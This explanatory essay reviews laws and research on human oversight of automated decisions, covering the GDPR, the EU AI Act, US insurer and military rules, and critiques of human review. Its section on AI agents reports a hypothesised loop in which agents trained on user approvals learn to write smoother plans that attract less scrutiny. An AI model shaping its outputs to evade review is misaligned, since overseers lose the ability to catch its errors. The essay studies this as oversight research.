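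Someone who holds this view can accept that a machine would make fewer mistakes and still object to letting it decide whom to kill or imprison. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, used similar language in August, calling the autonomous targeting of people by machines a "moral red line".

If a person in charge makes more fatal mistakes than the machine would, more people die, and those who still believe on principle that a person should decide need to explain why that is acceptable. They could argue that someone about to lose their liberty or life is owed a decision by a person who can understand what that means and answer for it. This argument is more persuasive for a prison sentence than for an emergency diagnosis, where the patient mainly wants to survive.

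The Pope's demand for oversight also differs from his rule against delegation. A system that fires unless its crew stops it could satisfy the demand for oversight but still break the rule, because the system has taken over the decision even if the crew oversees it well. His standard of oversight is demanding, however. The officer who approved the Minab strike presumably had the power to refuse it, but the approval is hard to call informed because the officer was working from a label that was years out of date.

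### When each side is right

When errors can be measured, whether delegation helps overall depends largely on how often serious flaws arise and how long they last. Suppose people make 500 errors in 10,000 decisions a day. A system normally makes 200, but occasionally it develops a flaw that harms a further 5,000 people a day until someone stops it. Delegation normally spares 300 people a day from errors, so a flaw that lasts one day cancels about 17 days of benefit.

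| How long each flaw lasts | Delegation does less harm if flaws arise less often than once every |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 17 days |
| 10 days | 167 days |
| 1,000 days | 46 years |

Australia took about three years to stop Robodebt. An agency that takes that long to stop a flawed system would need one that almost never developed a serious flaw. It could tolerate a much less reliable system if it could stop a flaw within a day.

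The table compares the system with people working alone, but the real alternative is often people using the same system as a decision aid. If people using the aid would make 250 errors a day, delegation saves only 50 people a day, and a flaw that lasts one day cancels out 100 days of benefit. If they would make fewer than 200, delegation has no advantage in accuracy, though it may still be cheaper or faster. If they would make more than 500, which can happen when people misuse good advice badly enough, delegation has a larger advantage than the table shows.

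Driverless cars suit delegation fairly well. People notice crashes quickly, the company can take its cars off the road, and a human driver can't usefully review each turn of the wheel. A faulty update that reached every car at once would still be dangerous. Fraud accusations suit delegation badly, because the people accused may not know how to object and the agency may gain from its own mistakes. In missile defence, a person may not have time to decide, so the choice is between a system that might shoot down a friendly aircraft and one that might let a missile through.

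Organisations can also make it less likely that a flaw will harm many people by limiting how many decisions a new system makes, or by having people decide a random sample of its cases without seeing its answers. If skilled staff did this for 100 of 10,000 cases a day, a flaw that caused errors in half of all cases would be obvious on the first day. A flaw that caused an error in one case in 1,000 would turn up in the sample about once every ten days, by which time it would have harmed about 100 people.

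## Laws and policies that require human review

Most laws about automated decisions try to keep a person involved, but the person's role varies. One law requires a doctor to spot the software's mistakes, while another leaves it to the person affected to complain about them. Such a law can protect people only if the person it relies on is able to carry out that role.

### When a score counts as a decision

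Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can usually ask for a human to step in and can contest the result.

Because of the word "solely", an organization might escape the rule by having an employee approve every output unread. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws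 strongly" on it, as PayTechLaw's *ECJ on data processing practices of credit agencies* explains.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The judges took that description from the German court that referred the case, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), so the ruling gives little guidance on less extreme cases. A bank that follows the score 70% of the time can't tell from the ruling whether it draws strongly on the score.

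Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations can make most such decisions if they tell the person, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Most of the protection therefore comes after the decision, and it works only for people who notice a mistake and can fight it. In Robodebt's pilots, only about 40% of people made contact.

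The Act doesn't define how much involvement is meaningful, though organisations must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) summarises a test that the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, set out in 2020 under the old law. Under this test, reviewers must have the authority and competence to disagree with the software, and must weigh its output alongside all other relevant information. A merely "rubberstamped" decision still counts as automated, and the regulator warned that a decision may too if reviewers agree with the software too often.

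How often people agree with software is a poor measure of whether they are thinking for themselves. Suppose a lender's software gets 95% of its yes-or-no decisions right. Staff who study every file and catch every error will agree with it 95% of the time. Staff who read nothing and overrule one recommendation in ten at random will agree with it only 90% of the time and be right 86% of the time, yet they look more independent by the regulator's measure. Records of which documents people opened, and for how long, would be better evidence of independent judgment.

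### American rules on insurers

Some American states have passed narrower laws about health insurance. A 2024 California law lets insurers use AI to review requests for care, but only a doctor or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A stricter 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each denial on those grounds individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

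The stricter wording matters because a doctor signed each of Cigna's denials, in an average of 1.2 seconds, and a rule that only requires a doctor's decision could leave that practice almost unchanged. The practice could not plausibly count as individual review, and an inspector could show this from the company's own time records. But an insurer could appear to comply by having doctors keep each file open for two minutes.

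### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has more detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many of those used in medicine, policing, benefits and the courts. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 14*, the companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
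- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this rule. The second check adds little if both people compare the same blurred photograph with the same suggested face.

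Article 14 of the EU AI Act refers to automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite problem of rejecting good advice.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the hospital or agency using the software should share the duty that the article places on the provider. The provider controls the software and its instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, training and accountability, which the hospital or agency controls. Another article requires these organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will only add a warning to the manual. In their view, the requirement that oversight be effective means that providers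 must take steps that actually reduce the bias.

This would be difficult to enforce because awareness is a state of mind and a single wrong decision rarely proves automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on psychologists who examine the working conditions and records, such as those showing how long each decision took.

The experts would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose provider counts a result as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If an employer interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The result is unfair by the provider's standard, but an employer may disagree, and European discrimination law has relied less on such statistics than on context and judges' intuition.

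A provider that wants to avoid blame for automation bias may also encourage overseers to reject the software's advice too often. Suppose stern warnings made the hypothetical radiologist from earlier follow 90% of correct advice instead of 95%, and 50% of wrong advice instead of 60%. She would show less automation bias, but her accuracy with the 90% accurate software would fall from 89.5% to 86%.

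None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| High-risk systems | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as benefits, policing, migration and the courts | 2 December 2027 |
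| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A benefits agency that starts using an existing fraud-scoring system in November 2027 could have until August 2030 to comply. A private clinic might never have to comply when using diagnostic software that was on sale before August 2028, if the software's design doesn't change much.

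The amendments also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take steps to support this, as White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm reported that a related proposal to amend the GDPR was still under negotiation.

### Military policies

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version, which Kahn and colleagues still cited in May 2026, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

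This directive requires the military to test weapons realistically and train the people who use them. Senior officials must also review most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though supervised defences against incoming missiles are exempt from this review. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Commanders and officials therefore exercise much of their judgement in advance, which makes sense when a crew has only seconds to act. But the Patriot shootdowns show that judgement made in advance can fail when a system built and rehearsed for one kind of threat meets another.

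The directive was written for weapons, and Maven does not fire them. Brian Hudson reports in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece, that a defence bill in the House of Representatives would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development and recommendations to attack. Hudson also wants a rule requiring the military, after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, to suspend the system for similar missions, order an independent review and explain the system's role publicly.

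Such a rule would shorten the time a flaw lasts without relying on a reviewer to notice it, but it would reduce harm only if the replacement were safer. Staff who planned strikes by hand from the database that mislabelled the Minab school could repeat the error unless the suspension also gave them time to check the data.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers software that only advises. It says states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, but it isn't legally binding. The West Point experiment only tentatively supports the idea that training helps. Some US Centcom staff reportedly trusted Maven too much three years after the declaration was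 launched.

A group of government experts has been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN. Kahn and colleagues quote its May 2025 draft text, which would have states take steps to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The draft is not binding, and one country can block an agreement because the group works by consensus. The talks also cover only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so they exclude programs that recommend a target to an officer.

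### Green's criticism

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them into three groups.

| Approach | Policies | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by software | 20 | GDPR | Token human involvement can be enough to avoid the rule |
| Stress that a person has discretion | 14 | Wisconsin's ruling on risk scores | People often overrule software when it is right |
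| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | Its conditions are hard to meet or don't improve decisions |

Green argues that people can't reliably do what policies requiring human review ask of them, and that these policies therefore make bad systems look safe.

The evidence for the first flaw includes much of the research already described on automation bias, explanations and judges' overrides, along with cases from policing. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Green also cites one contrary result, from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a risk tool's errors.

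Green's main example of the second flaw is the Wisconsin case. The state's supreme court was worried about errors and bias in risk scores but allowed judges to consult them, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the court's original worry returns.

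Such rules can also shift blame onto junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators. But the chief's department had chosen to use the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, an officer would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches.

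Green would replace these rules with "institutional oversight." Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. An agency shouldn't use an algorithm without evidence that it improves people's decisions.

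The first flaw is well supported if review is meant to catch the software's errors. But in the 2024 meta-analysis, people with AI did clearly better on average than people alone. A benefits office could therefore make better decisions by giving staff a good tool, even if they rarely noticed its mistakes. The second flaw is harder to establish. Green shows that officials defended algorithms by pointing to human oversight, but not that they would have abandoned the algorithms without it.

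### Replies to Green

Organisations can test whether their reviewers are effective, which the presence of an approval button does not show. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how often people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long this takes and whether they fix the problems.

An agency could plant 50 errors among ordinary cases before a system goes live. If reviewers caught 30, their true detection rate would probably lie between about 46% and 72%, which is precise enough to reject a plan that assumed they would catch 95%. Such a test would provide the kind of evidence that Green's institutional oversight requires. It might overstate reviewers' usual detection rate, though, because people who know about the test will look harder than usual.

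Human review also gives people someone to appeal to, which can be valuable even if reviewers are bad at catching errors beforehand. Green doubts that appeals improve most decisions, because the reviewer still has to judge when to override the software. He also objects that appeals put the burden on people the decision has already harmed.

Michigan's experience supports only the second objection. The people who heard appeals upheld 8% of the fraud findings, so they evidently did not defer to the computer. They had an advantage over someone who checks a score at a desk, because claimants could bring new evidence, such as payslips. But many claimants did not learn of the accusation in time to appeal.

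Requiring a person to explain and answer for a decision can also make an organisation more accountable, but only if that person has real control over the decision. Otherwise the rule creates the kind of scapegoat that Elish described.

*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that the debate focuses too much on one person and one machine. Professionals learn to recognise errors partly by arguing with colleagues, talking to developers and listening to the people their decisions affect. A confident AI answer may make them less likely to ask a colleague. If Banks is right, a hospital could comply with every item in Article 14 and still weaken its oversight by leaving each radiologist alone with the software. The essay proposes this theory but doesn't test it.

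### Oversight of AI agents

Supervising an AI agent is much harder than reviewing one risk score, because the agent may search files, write code and send messages in hundreds of steps. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents, as companies now build them, erode the oversight they depend on. Users have to pursue their own goals while approving actions that come faster than they can follow. After many routine requests, they stop reading what they approve. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they become worse at judging it.

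Training could make this worse. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer treats the approval as a sign of success, the next version may learn to write smoother plans that attract even less scrutiny, though nobody intended this. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility but do not show that it happens.

The cited research offers fairly direct evidence of shortcuts. Experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence for a lasting loss of ability is weaker. It includes users' own reports and an early study of brain activity during essay writing, and the colonoscopy studies conflict. This evidence also doesn't separate the effect of supervising an agent from the effect of doing less of the work.

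Mitchell and colleagues suggest many remedies, which they want developers and employers to combine:

- Users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or say what evidence would change their mind before a high-stakes approval.
- The agent works freely within set limits and asks for approval only when an action has serious consequences.
- Managers plant known errors in the agent's output, and a reviewer who misses them takes a break or gets more training.
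- Reviewers rotate between tasks, regularly work without AI and don't benefit personally from approving the output.

Fewer approval requests could give users much more time to review each one. If an agent asks for approval 500 times and each check takes 30 seconds, the user spends more than four hours on them. If it asked only about the 20 most serious actions, the user could spend 12.5 minutes on each in the same total time. But someone has to decide in advance which actions are serious, and they could miss a harmless-looking step that deletes records.

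The paper doesn't test these remedies together, and it acknowledges that some have drawbacks. Users may dislike tools that make them think harder. Monitoring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers may learn to score well on what is measured instead of checking properly.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This is plausible for general-purpose agents. The radiologists in the MASAI trial worked well with AI for 20 months, but their software did one narrow task.

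*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues instead that people can oversee an agent by setting guardrails beforehand, since continuous review would defeat the purpose of using one, and that this would arguably satisfy Article 14. Utah's prescribing AI, for example, can choose only from a short list of acne treatments. Mitchell and colleagues object that nobody can list every way a flexible agent might fail, so someone still has to watch it while it runs. Guardrails should therefore work best for agents with a narrow job, but those that restrict what an agent can access can also limit the damage from failures nobody predicted.

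### Have the rules improved decisions?

No published study appears to show that any of these rules has made decisions better or worse. That is unsurprising for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which haven't taken effect, but the GDPR has applied since 2018. Green found that policymakers who called for human oversight rarely cited evidence that it works, and those who did cite research usually expressed doubts.

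The closest evidence comes from experiments on particular measures, and the results for the least expensive ones are discouraging. Telling the students in Skitka's study that they must verify the aid's instructions made no difference, so a legal duty to stay alert may not achieve much by itself. Rules that give reviewers more time or better evidence have a stronger rationale, but nobody has tested them as laws. A rule might also have benefits that don't show up in reviewers' decisions, for example if an agency decides not to buy a bad system because of the cost of complying.
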